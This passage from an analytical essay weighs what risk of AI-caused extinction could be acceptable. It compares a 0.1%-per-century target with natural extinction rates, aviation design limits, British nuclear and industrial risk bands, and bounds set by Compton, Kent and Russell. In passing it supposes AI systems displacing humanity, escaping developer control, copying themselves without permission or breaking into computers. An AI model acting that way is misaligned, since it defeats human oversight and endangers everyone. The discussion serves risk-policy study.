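James Fodor, who criticised the book soon after it came out, thinks Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics are far too high. He also complains that Ord doesn't show how he reached them. Ord says they draw on more than the chapters contain, so readers can't check them.

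Fodor's own estimate for AI starts with a 50% chance that AI able to outperform people at essentially everything arrives within a century. He then puts 10% on each of three further conditions: that it gains the power to displace humanity, that it has a reason to, and that it either kills everyone or keeps control for good. Multiplying these gives 1 in 2,000, about 200 times lower than Ord's figure.

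He doubts that intelligence alone brings power. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power by winning loyalty and taking over existing organisations, and he thinks a system without a body would find that hard. He also objects that Ord pictures an AI that maximises a reward, when people often settle for what is good enough. An AI in charge might also change its goals later, so a bad start might not be permanent.

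For engineered pandemics, he multiplies the probabilities of five steps and gets 2 in a million, against Ord's 1 in 30. Much of the gap comes from his first step, a 1% chance that a pathogen able to cause extinction is even possible. Such a pathogen would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people, while Ebola at its worst kills about 90% of those infected. But the two estimates cover different events, since Ord's includes a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recover.

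One reader who disagreed with Fodor about AI put 80%, 5%, 30% and 99% into Fodor's four steps and got about 1%. The reader then argued that the steps were wrong, because the danger was more likely to come from many AI systems acting together than from one that overpowered everyone. Replacing the two middle steps with a 10% chance of many systems doing this gave 8%. The answer rose almost sevenfold although the reader's overall view of AI had not changed, so the choice of steps matters about as much as the numbers.

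Fodor asks people not to take his figures very seriously, and his reason for the 50% is much less convincing now. He had argued that deep learning, the technique behind today's systems, faced fundamental limits. If we treat the arrival of such AI as certain and keep his other steps, his estimate doubles to exactly one in a thousand. By either figure, the risk is already at or below the sample target.

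### From a natural rate to a target for AI

Ord does not seem to propose one in a thousand as a goal. He writes that humanity must bring its risk down to "a sustainable level", without giving a number. The goal he does name, existential security, is stricter than a steady 0.1% per century.

Published arguments from anyone else for one in a thousand as a goal for AI are hard to find, but the case is easy to imagine. At that level, AI would add no more risk than the most that nature could plausibly have posed, and humanity has lived with nature's risks for 2,000 centuries. The number also comes from fossils, so neither AI companies nor their critics chose it to suit themselves.

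The general idea predates the current debate about AI. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper from 2000, discusses the view that a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risks people cannot avoid. One version, the "asteroid test", treats a large asteroid impact as the greatest natural extinction risk that scientists can estimate reasonably well, and sets the limit at about one in a billion per year. That is 1 in 10 million per century, 10,000 times stricter than the sample target.

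The paper also contains an objection to all such tests. If an industry killed 10,000 people a year without their consent, few people would excuse it on the grounds that natural causes kill far more. A 0.1% risk of extinction per century amounts to an average of 80,000 expected deaths a year in a population of eight billion, not counting people not yet born. Unlike supervolcanoes, AI results from people's decisions, and some of those people profit from it, so they need a better justification than the existence of natural risks.

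Even someone who accepts the comparison with nature has to choose which natural rate to use:

| Natural standard | Limit per century |
|---|---|
| Upper bound from 200,000 years of survival, 10% likelihood | 1 in 870 |
| Typical lifespan of a hominin species | 1 in 9,700 |
| Ord's estimate for natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Frequency of mass extinctions (18 in 541 million years) | 1 in 300,000 |
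| Asteroid test | 1 in 10 million |

A target of one in 1,000 per century is at the lenient end because it is based on an upper bound for natural extinction risk. Ord's estimate of that risk is one in 10,000, a figure that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also uses. By this estimate, an AI risk of one in 1,000 would be ten times the natural risk, so the standard of "no more danger than nature" supports a target of one in 10,000 or lower.

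An upper bound is also a poor target because it rises as the evidence gets weaker. If archaeologists had found only 20,000 years of human remains, the same method would give a bound of about 1 in 87. Developers could then take ten times the risk only because less was known about the past.

AI is also only one of several man-made dangers. If ten technologies were each allowed a 0.1% risk per century, the total would be about 1%. Humans have survived so long that a natural extinction risk that high is all but ruled out. On Ord's estimates, cutting AI risk from one in ten to one in a thousand would still leave a total risk of about 7% this century, mostly from engineered pandemics and dangers he could not name.

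The natural rate is even less suitable for a target that covers all existential catastrophe. The fossil record shows how long people have existed, but civilisation is much younger, as farming began about 10,000 years ago. Applied to those hundred centuries, the method of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues can only put the risk of an unrecoverable collapse below about 2.3% per century. It can't put a limit on the risk of a permanent loss of control to machines, because there is no relevant data.

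The natural rate measures a state risk, so it is a more sensible guide to the risk in each century after superhuman AI arrives than to the risk of the transition itself. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that a superintelligent system with the right goals could reduce the natural risk by protecting people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, or by helping them settle space. If it removed all of Ord's natural risk of one in 10,000 per century, the reduction would take about ten centuries to offset a one-time risk of 0.1% from building the system.

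## What "as safe as commercial aviation" would mean

Commercial aviation is a more familiar standard than the natural extinction rate, and it involves a technology that people built and then made much safer. Campaigners already use the comparison. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* cites an average estimate among AI researchers of a 14% chance of very bad outcomes, such as extinction, once someone builds superintelligent AI. It asks whether readers would join a test flight if aircraft engineers gave the same odds of a crash.

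Two aviation numbers could serve as the standard. One is passengers' actual risk of death, which was about 1 in 13.7 million per boarding in 2018–2022. The other is the design limit for aircraft systems, which is one in a billion per flight hour. That limit applies separately to each way the systems could fail catastrophically, so it is not an aircraft's overall chance of crashing.

### The safety record

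The figure of 13.7 million comes from Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Jan Reig Torra, who divided boardings by passenger deaths. Barnett prefers this measure to deaths per mile because it reflects a passenger's chance of dying on a flight. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, so flying is now about 39 times safer. The risk has roughly halved every decade.

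Averages like these can depend on a single crash. In the two safest groups of countries, which include the United States, the European Union, China and India, the risk in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million. Of the 153 passengers who died there, 123 were on one China Eastern flight. Without that crash, the risk would have been about 1 in 400 million. In the rest of the world, the risk was more than 36 times as high as in the safest group.

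Single years vary even more. *Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) notes that accidents killed seven of the four billion people who flew on scheduled flights in 2017. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations' aviation agency, counted 72 deaths in 2023 and 296 in 2024 (ICAO, 2025). For 2025, ICAO reports 387 deaths, or 78 per billion passengers, about 1 in 12.8 million. The Flight Safety Foundation attributes 260 of those deaths, including 19 on the ground, to the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad.

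Even the direction of the trend in fatal accidents can depend on who is counting. ICAO counted ten in 2024 and four in 2025, while IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted seven and then eight. The two organisations cover different sets of flights and define accidents differently. ICAO's figures are for scheduled flights, for example, while IATA also includes charter flights and trips to reposition empty aircraft. An accident rate is an observed frequency, but it still depends on which flights and events are counted.

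Barnett and Reig Torra left Covid-19 deaths out of their main figures. They estimate that infections on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. At IATA's recent average of 198 deaths on board per year, crashes would take 24 years to kill as many people. In the United States, most of the deaths from these infections were among non-passengers who caught the virus from passengers. A standard that counts only deaths among users would be even less suitable for AI, since an AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used AI.

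IATA's stated goal is zero accidents and zero deaths, and ICAO also aspires to zero deaths, so neither number is the industry's target. The record shows how safe airlines have been so far, and the design limit is a threshold that helps regulators decide whether to approve an aircraft.

### How regulators arrived at one in a billion

The design limit dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were writing safety standards for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how they reached it:

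1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10^−6.
2. The regulators estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused about 10% of these accidents. All such failures together should therefore occur less than once per 10 million hours, or 10^−7.
3. Adding up the probability of every possible failure was impractical. The regulators assumed instead that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways for its systems to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share of the total.

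The calculation is 10^−6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^−9 per flight hour. *AMJ 25.1309*, older guidance from European regulators, starts from the same accident rate and 10% share. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and still uses the same numbers.

The accident rate was an observation, the 10% was a rough estimate, and the 100 was an assumption made for convenience. If the regulators had assumed 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, the limit would be one in ten billion. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan describe the rule as keeping the probability of critical system failures below one in a billion flight hours, but they leave out the step that divides the total among many failures.

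The FAA calls a failure catastrophic if it would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning nobody expects it to happen in the entire working life of all aircraft of that type. The limit is only "on the order of" one in a billion, so a calculated rate of up to three in a billion can still pass.

Approval requires more than a low calculated probability of failure. The design must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is, except in a few extreme cases. If experience suggests that a failure can occur, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough to rule it out. The FAA also states that its numbers are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

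Over the past two decades, the United States has had about one fatal accident per 20 million flight hours, according to *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, a page on the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. That rate is 50 times the design limit of one in a billion. This is consistent with the rule, since the limit covers one type of system failure and accidents have many other causes.

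The limit of one in a billion per hour applies to each failure condition separately, so the total risk from AI would depend on how many there are. A century has about 876,600 hours, so a single danger that stayed exactly at the limit would carry a risk of about 0.088%, close to the sample target of 0.1%. A hundred such dangers would add up to about 8.4%. Even the four broad causes in Kauk's list (malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures and rogue AI) would add up to 0.35% if each were at the limit.

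### From one flight to a century

If the risk of death is 1 in 13.7 million per boarding, the chance of dying on one of n flights is 1 − (1 − 1/13,700,000)^n. This reaches 0.1% at about 13,700 flights. A 0.1% risk per century is therefore about the same as the risk from taking a flight every 2.7 days for a hundred years.

The comparison depends on which period of aviation we choose:

| Record | Passenger risk per boarding | Boardings that add up to 0.1% | Pace over a century |
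|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 350 | One every 104 days |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 750 | One every 49 days |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1,300 | One every 28 days |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2,700 | One every 14 days |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 7,900 | One every 4.6 days |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 13,700 | One every 2.7 days |
| 2018–2022, two safest groups of countries | 1 in 80 million | 80,000 | About two a day |
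| 2017 alone | 1 in 570 million | 570,000 | About sixteen a day |

At the 2018–2022 rate, PauseAI's 14% corresponds to about two million boardings, or more than fifty a day for a century.

It is much less clear what a flight would be in AI development. It could be the whole transition to superhuman AI, the release of one model, or one day of running powerful systems. The table below shows the total risk per century if each "flight" carries a 1 in 13.7 million risk of extinction, and the maximum risk each could carry under the sample target.

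| One "flight" is | Flights per century | Total risk at the airline rate | Risk allowed per flight under a 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole transition to superhuman AI | 1 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| One of twenty generations of systems | 20 | 1 in 685,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| A year of operation | 100 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A new model, with ten a year | 1,000 | 1 in 13,700 | 1 in 1 million |
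| A day of operation | 36,525 | 1 in 375 | 1 in 37 million |
| An hour of operation | 876,600 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 880 million |

The promise that AI will be as safe as a flight could thus mean a total risk anywhere from 1 in 13.7 million to 1 in 16. The aviation standard is far stricter than 0.1% per century if the whole transition counts as one flight, but more lenient if every day counts as one. A developer could make the promise sound stricter or easier to meet by changing the unit, so the comparison is of little use until someone specifies the number of flights.

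### Expected deaths and the risk to everyone

Counting deaths avoids the problem of defining a flight. At today's population of about 8.3 billion, the sample target allows 83,000 expected deaths a year. That is more than 200 times ICAO's count of airline deaths for 2025 and about 420 times IATA's five-year average. To match the 2025 toll, an extinction target would have to be about 1 in 210,000 per century.

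The target's average of 1 in 100,000 per year equals the risk to an individual from about 137 boardings. A pilot or a very busy consultant might fly that often, but the average person boards only about 0.6 flights a year (five billion boardings among 8.3 billion people). The sample target therefore matches aviation's risk to an extremely frequent flyer and is much higher than the risk to a typical person.

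Suppose everyone on Earth took 137 flights a year at the current level of safety. Each person would face the same risk as under the AI target, and the expected number of deaths would also be the same, 83,000 a year. But the deaths from flying would be spread across hundreds of crashes each year. After a century, they would total more than eight million, and humanity would still exist. Under the AI target, there is a 99.9% chance over the century that AI kills nobody and a 0.1% chance that it kills everybody, which would also prevent any future generations from existing.

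The airline accident rate is tolerable partly because each crash kills only a tiny fraction of humanity. From 2021 to 2025, IATA counted one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, and airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025. If every fatal accident killed everyone on Earth, humanity would survive for less than eight weeks on average, even though each flight would be no more likely to have a fatal accident than it is now.

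The FAA's rules become stricter as the consequences get worse. A failure that slightly increases the crew's workload may happen about once per thousand flight hours. The limit is once per 100,000 hours for a failure that significantly reduces safety margins, once per 10 million for one that could kill a few people, and once per billion for a catastrophe. This last category covers everything from two deaths up, so there is no separate limit for a failure that kills eight billion people.

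Passengers also choose to fly, and they get a journey in return. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about astronauts. NASA requires that a launch have no more than a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew, who are volunteers and know the danger. The sample target is less than four times as strict, and it covers billions of people who never volunteered.

### How aviation became safe

Early aviation was nowhere near these standards. The Wright brothers had an accident on the day of their first powered flights in 1903, and the first death in an aeroplane accident followed in 1908. An air-safety researcher says in Gizmodo's *Flying is safe thanks to data and cooperation* that there have been more than 89,000 accidents since. Commercial aviation had 51 fatal accidents in 1929. Downer calculates in *Book Review: Close Calls* that the same rate per mile would now mean over 7,000 fatal crashes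 a year.

Accident investigations did much to lower the rate. Yudkowsky and Soares quote a US report on an accident in which an engine fan blade broke off. Investigators traced the break to a fatigue crack that had started near where engineers had predicted the greatest stress. The blade had gone through 32,636 cycles. A similar blade had failed in 2016 after 38,152 cycles, and between 2017 and 2019 inspectors found cracks in 15 more blades on engines of the same type, after an average of about 33,000 cycles. Airlines could then check other blades of about that age for cracks before the blades broke.

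This kind of learning is possible only if investigators, wreckage and a large fleet of similar aircraft remain after the accident. Governments also have to share what they find. IATA judged that states had met their treaty obligations on accident reports in only 63% of the investigations it examined from 2019 to 2023. In Africa, which had the highest accident rate in 2025, the figure was 19%.

Regulation turned many of these lessons into requirements. Behrens and Özcan write that governments set the acceptable level of risk, manufacturers and airlines must show they meet it before they can get a licence, and regulators then audit them repeatedly. LSE's *Why flying is safer than ever* (2018) gives more of the credit to openness, because the industry taught people to speak up about mistakes, and warns that a strict and punitive approach can backfire. It concedes that aviation's lessons "have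 been written in blood", since the industry paid serious attention only after many accidents.

Humanity could not learn from its own extinction, but it might learn from smaller failures, as airlines now do from near misses. An AI system that escaped its developer's control and was caught would give investigators a great deal to study. These lessons would help most if the final catastrophe had the same causes as the smaller failures. They would help much less if the danger appeared only once a system was powerful enough to defeat humanity, because no weaker system would have shown the same fault. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something close to the second case, and argue that humanity gets only one real attempt.

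*The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) gives another reason to doubt that other industries can copy aviation's success. Demonstrating a billion hours of reliability in a laboratory would take more than 114,000 years of testing without a failure, so regulators cannot really establish such numbers before an aircraft enters service. Yet jetliners are about as reliable as the calculations predict. Downer attributes this to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and learning from large numbers of similar aircraft already in service. He argues that this method does not carry over to nuclear reactors, which are too few and too varied to provide such a record. He also discusses Concorde, for which British regulators originally devised the numbers.

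AI developers can accumulate service experience much faster than the nuclear power industry can, because millions of people can use copies of the same model. That experience is good evidence about common errors in the current model but much weaker evidence about a more capable successor, and developers release successors far more often than Boeing designs a new airliner.

Aviation also had a long time to improve. At its pace of halving the risk every decade, getting from the February 2026 summit's median estimate of 25% to 0.1% would take about eighty years. If superhuman AI arrives much sooner, reaching 0.1% first would require either a faster way to reduce the risk or more time.

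### Objections to the comparison, and a case for keeping it

At the AI Action Summit in 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute and the OECD's AI unit brought together experts to discuss risk thresholds, including people from AI companies, the European Union's AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a blog post about the meeting that does not necessarily represent the OECD's official views, has a section called "Beware the analogy". Participants pointed out that the most advanced AI systems are new and constantly changing, that there is little data on past incidents, and that the systems have so many uses that it is hard to estimate all the risks they might pose.

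Some participants replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. Concorde supports their point, since regulators chose numbers for an aircraft unlike any already in airline service. But those regulators could start from the accident rate of ordinary airliners. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and ordinary chatbot errors are a poor substitute. Novelty is therefore a weak reason not to choose a limit, though it is a strong reason to doubt a calculation that a new system meets it.

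The one-in-a-billion rule works only if engineers can list the ways an aircraft's systems might fail and give each a share of the total allowed risk. The assumption of 100 failure conditions was crude, but an aircraft at least has a known set of parts and one main job. A general-purpose AI system has so many uses that nobody has a complete list of the ways it could contribute to human extinction. A developer could keep every danger on its list below the limit and still miss a larger one.

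Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long worked on keeping AI under human control, wants to keep aviation as a standard of proof. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he argues that AI must become more like aviation and nuclear power, with developers responsible for showing that their systems are safe. Companies often complain that they cannot make high-confidence statements about their systems and that strict rules would let China win. Russell replies that they cannot make such statements because of the technology they chose.

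Russell illustrates the point with an imaginary history in which the aviation industry gave up on machines and bred ever larger birds to carry passengers. When the breeders asked for certification, the FAA replied that in tests the birds had eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, and asked the breeders to come back when they could prove the birds were safe. The breeders instead lobbied Congress to get rid of the rules, and the public suffered the consequences.

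Since "safe" is too vague to prove, Russell would start with clearly unacceptable behaviour, such as AI systems copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists on biological weapons. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems would not do these things. The list would leave out some routes to extinction, but it would give regulators something definite to check.

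Downer's work complicates Russell's case, because aviation regulators lack the kind of advance proof that Russell wants from AI developers. They trust a new airliner largely because it resembles older ones that have flown safely for years. The first superhuman AI system would have no such predecessors, so regulators applying the same standard would have to demand a different form of evidence or refuse approval, even if the developer calculated the risk to be below one in a billion.

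## Stricter numbers from nuclear regulation, collider physics and Stuart Russell

Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had worked on nuclear reactors, made "how safe is safe enough?" a research question in 1969. He studied the risks people already accepted and estimated that they tolerated about a thousand times more risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them, such as power generation. An AI catastrophe would kill people who never chose to use AI, so Starr's finding suggests a strict limit. Regulators and physicists have since proposed several limits for imposed risks, and the strictest are billions of times lower than 0.1% per century.

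### Limits on the risk to one person

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) explains that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the risk of death from reactor accidents below 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face. This 0.1% is a share of another risk, so it can't be compared directly with the sample target of 0.1% per century. If the risk of dying in an ordinary accident is about 1 in 2,000 a year, the goal allows 1 in 2 million a year. That is 0.005% per century, twenty times stricter than the sample target. Designers must also show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years.

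Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace dangers, sorts risks into three bands. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* gives these boundaries for a member of the public:

| Risk of death per year | Band | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable | The activity may not go ahead, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Tolerable | The operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) |
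| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Regulators usually ask for nothing more |

ALARP means cutting the risk until further cuts would cost grossly more than they gain.

The upper boundary began as an observation about dangerous jobs. A 1992 document on nuclear power stations, available from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), notes that a 1 in 1,000 risk of death a year is about the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepts. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced more. HSE made this the limit for workers and set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000. The risks in most industries are well below these limits. In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work, and in the late 1990s gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year.

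The sample target averages 1 in 100,000 a year for each person, which is in the middle band, at a tenth of the upper boundary and ten times the lower one. A target of 0.01% per century would reach the broadly acceptable band, while anything over 1% would be unacceptable. The February 2026 summit's median of 25% by 2100 is about 1 in 260 a year, which is 39 times the limit for the public and almost four times the limit for workers.

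Under the British scheme, developers who got the risk below 0.1% would still have to keep reducing it for as long as they could do so at a reasonable cost, and review it as knowledge improved.

The tolerable level of risk is a political choice even in the nuclear industry, which has decades of accident data. HSE describes its boundaries as guidelines, and the government is now reconsidering who should set them. Tolerable risk is central to ONR's decisions, but the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticises an overly conservative culture and says ministers, not individual regulators, should define the national standard. The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. In March 2026, HM Treasury promised in *Implementing the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce Review* (2026) to carry out the reforms by December 2027.

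### Limits that tighten with the death toll

The three bands don't account for how many people might die together. A chemical plant that exposes 100 neighbours to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death gets the same rating as an AI system that exposes 8.3 billion people to the same risk. HSE therefore has a second criterion for major industrial sites. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

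The second criterion also came from a particular case, Canvey Island on the Thames, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to people's homes. After the operators made improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable, and HSE based its criterion on that judgment.

Regulators often show such limits on a frequency–fatality curve, or FN-curve. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis gives the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people. Both axes usually have logarithmic scales, so each step multiplies the value by ten. A regulator draws a sloping line, and a site fails if its curve rises above it.

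The slope determines how much stricter the limit becomes as the death toll grows. With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of −2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which expresses a special aversion to large disasters. The following limits start from HSE's figure for 50 deaths:

| Deaths, at least | Limit per year, slope −1 | Limit per year, slope −2 |
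|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 5 million | 1 in 500 million | 1 in 50 trillion |
| 8.3 billion | 1 in 830 billion | 1 in 1.4 × 10^20 |

The last row extends the criterion far beyond its intended use. HSE warns that it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even dam failures, so the exact figures for extinction deserve little weight. But anyone who uses the British bands to defend a target of 0.1% per century should also explain why the British limit on large accidents does not apply. Applied to extinction with the gentler slope, that limit is 8.3 million times stricter than 1 in 100,000 a year. HSE also thinks society rejects some risks, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme.

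In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the general principle that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests one in ten million as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species, but he does not say over what period. He gets this number by dividing serious airline accidents by flights. Since an airline accident kills at most a few hundred people, his principle implies a much lower figure for extinction.

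### Compton and the burning atmosphere

The earliest known limit on extinction risk comes from the Second World War. Scientists building the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos considered whether an explosion could set off a chain reaction that burned the whole atmosphere. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a physicist who had helped lead the project. She reported that Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and that calculations had put the chance slightly lower.

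The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation produced this number. The main Los Alamos analysis was an argument from established physics that such a reaction would not spread. It contained no probability, and none could be derived from it. In 2000, Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, about the number. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

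Compton seems never to have corrected Buck's account, although it made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's life. Kent therefore thinks that Compton probably did say what Buck reported, and that he regarded three in a million as about the most the wartime project could justify. With roughly 2.3 billion people alive, that risk amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. It was a one-time risk, about 330 times smaller than the sample target allows per century.

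### The collider dispute of 1999–2000

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to run a collider that would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing strange quarks. If a strangelet were long-lived and negatively charged, it might attract ordinary nuclei and fuse with them, growing until it consumed the Earth. Physicists generally found the theoretical arguments against this convincing.

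Two groups also used astronomical evidence to argue that the collider was safe. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and astronomers would notice if strangelets from natural collisions destroyed stars at a high rate. From the observed rate of supernovae, Arnon Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance that the collider would rapidly destroy the Earth during its planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million. They concluded that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. But if the true risk per ten years equalled their bound, running it that long would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

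The other group, Wit Busza and colleagues, described Dar's bound as a hundred million times below the level required for safety. That would put the required level at a probability of two, which is impossible because probabilities cannot exceed one. They also wrote that their own bounds, some as high as 1 in 10,000, left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed these reassurances and revised their bounds to between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50 billion, depending on the assumptions. They now said they were not trying to decide what level of risk would be acceptable, and that the theoretical arguments were enough on their own.

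Kent objected that a tiny probability can still mean many expected deaths. With six billion people alive, Dar's bound allowed 120 expected deaths, and the weakest revised bound allowed 60,000. Kent doubts that any government would have approved a collider certain to kill 120 people. On standard principles of risk analysis, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as a certain loss of life equal to the expected number of deaths. The leader of the panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population.

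All these figures were upper bounds, and the true risk may well have been zero. The Moon's survival, like humanity's, is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Moon would have had about a 37% chance of lasting this long even if the risk were as high as the stated bounds.

No one had agreed on an acceptable risk before the calculations began, so the physicists judged for themselves whether their results were low enough. Kent wanted people to debate and agree on acceptable limits well before any such experiment, with experts who had no stake in the experiment taking part.

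### Kent's bound from radiation rules

Kent looked for such a limit in the rules that Britain's National Radiological Protection Board applied to nuclear waste sites. His argument has four steps:

1. The board required the yearly risk of serious harm to the most exposed people to be below 1 in 100,000. It wanted operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below 1 in a million.
2. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people. Kent takes five deaths as typical, and treats a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing them as the most that policy allows.
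3. Killing six billion people is at least 1.2 billion times as bad as killing five, so it must be at least 1.2 billion times less likely: 10^−6 × 5 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^−15 per year.
4. If society is especially averse to large disasters, the acceptable risk must be far below 10^−15.

He then adds future generations. If about ten billion people live at any one time, each for a hundred years, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction now would prevent 10^17 lives. That is ten million times the present population, so the bound falls to 10^−22 per year.

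In the first step, Kent uses the stricter of two numbers, a firm limit of 1 in a million that one part of the rules sets for unlikely natural events that could cause severe harm. The general limit is 1 in 100,000, and starting from it would raise the bound to about 10^−14. The most exposed group can also number a few hundred people instead of five, which would raise the bound by up to another factor of a hundred.

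The third step matters far more, because it accounts for nine of the fifteen orders of magnitude in Kent's bound. The board's rule limits the risk to each exposed person. It does not require a site with 500 neighbours to be a hundred times safer than a site with five, and the limit would still be 1 in a million if the whole world were exposed. Kent turns it into a limit on total deaths. He has a good reason to do so, but it comes from his general argument about expected deaths, not from the radiation rules.

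The result depends on which policy is scaled up. HSE's criterion for 50 deaths, scaled up in the same way, gives about 1 in a trillion per year, roughly a thousand times more lenient than Kent's bound. Waste disposal is among the most strictly regulated activities, and there is no obvious reason to use it as the model for everything else.

The adjustment for future lives depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If other causes posed a constant extinction risk of 0.1% per century, humanity would last 1,000 centuries on average, not ten million. Future lives would then outnumber present ones by about a thousand to one, and the bound would be 10^−18 instead of 10^−22.

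Some critics told Kent that limits like these were utopian and would stop many ordinary activities as well as colliders. He answers that regulators already use limits of one in a million quite widely, and that more research before the collider opened could almost certainly have greatly lowered the bounds on the risk. He concedes that his limits leave out the benefits of taking a risk, and that counting them might make 10^−15 too strict.

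### Russell's figure for AI

Stuart Russell compares AI with nuclear power. Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* quotes him from a December 2025 interview. Russell says that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million per year, an acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

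This multiple makes sense if AI company leaders' estimates apply to a whole century. A 10% risk spread evenly over a hundred years is about 0.1% per year, which is 100,000 times one in 100 million and a million times one in a billion. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that a month later, at a conference in Munich, Russell compared a risk of one in ten with a limit of one in 100 million and got a larger multiple, ten million. That is correct only if the whole 10% risk falls within one year.

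Russell's starting point also varies. In Munich, he gave the accepted risk of a meltdown as one in a million per year. Both figures are much stricter than the US requirement on core damage, 1 in 10,000 per year for each reactor, although core damage does not always become a full meltdown. The 1992 British document estimated that a modern station's yearly chance of a large release of radioactivity was "significantly lower than 1 in 100 000". A limit for one reactor also allows more risk worldwide. If about 440 reactors each had a yearly risk of one in ten million, a meltdown would happen somewhere about once in 23,000 years.

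Russell makes the limit for extinction only ten to a hundred times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, which is a small step given how much worse extinction would be. If a meltdown killed 1,000 people, extinction would kill 8.3 million times as many. A limit scaled to the number of deaths would be about 1 in 83 trillion per year.

Russell has a second argument for nearly the same number. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his testimony of 2 December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI. He said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar dangers, and that people would accept something closer to 1 in 100 million per year. That equals one in a million per century, which is Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets. Kent's range for extinction by an asteroid, one in 100 million to one in a billion per year,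 is the same as Russell's. The asteroid comparison therefore fits Russell's figure better than the nuclear one, though Kent rejects the idea that a natural risk can excuse an avoidable one.

In January 2026, Russell told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that the acceptable risk of human extinction would presumably be zero. He conceded the point when the interviewer objected that countries do not demand zero risk from weapons. The lowest nonzero limit he has given is one in a billion per year. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity would have about a 99.9% chance of avoiding extinction from AI for a million years.

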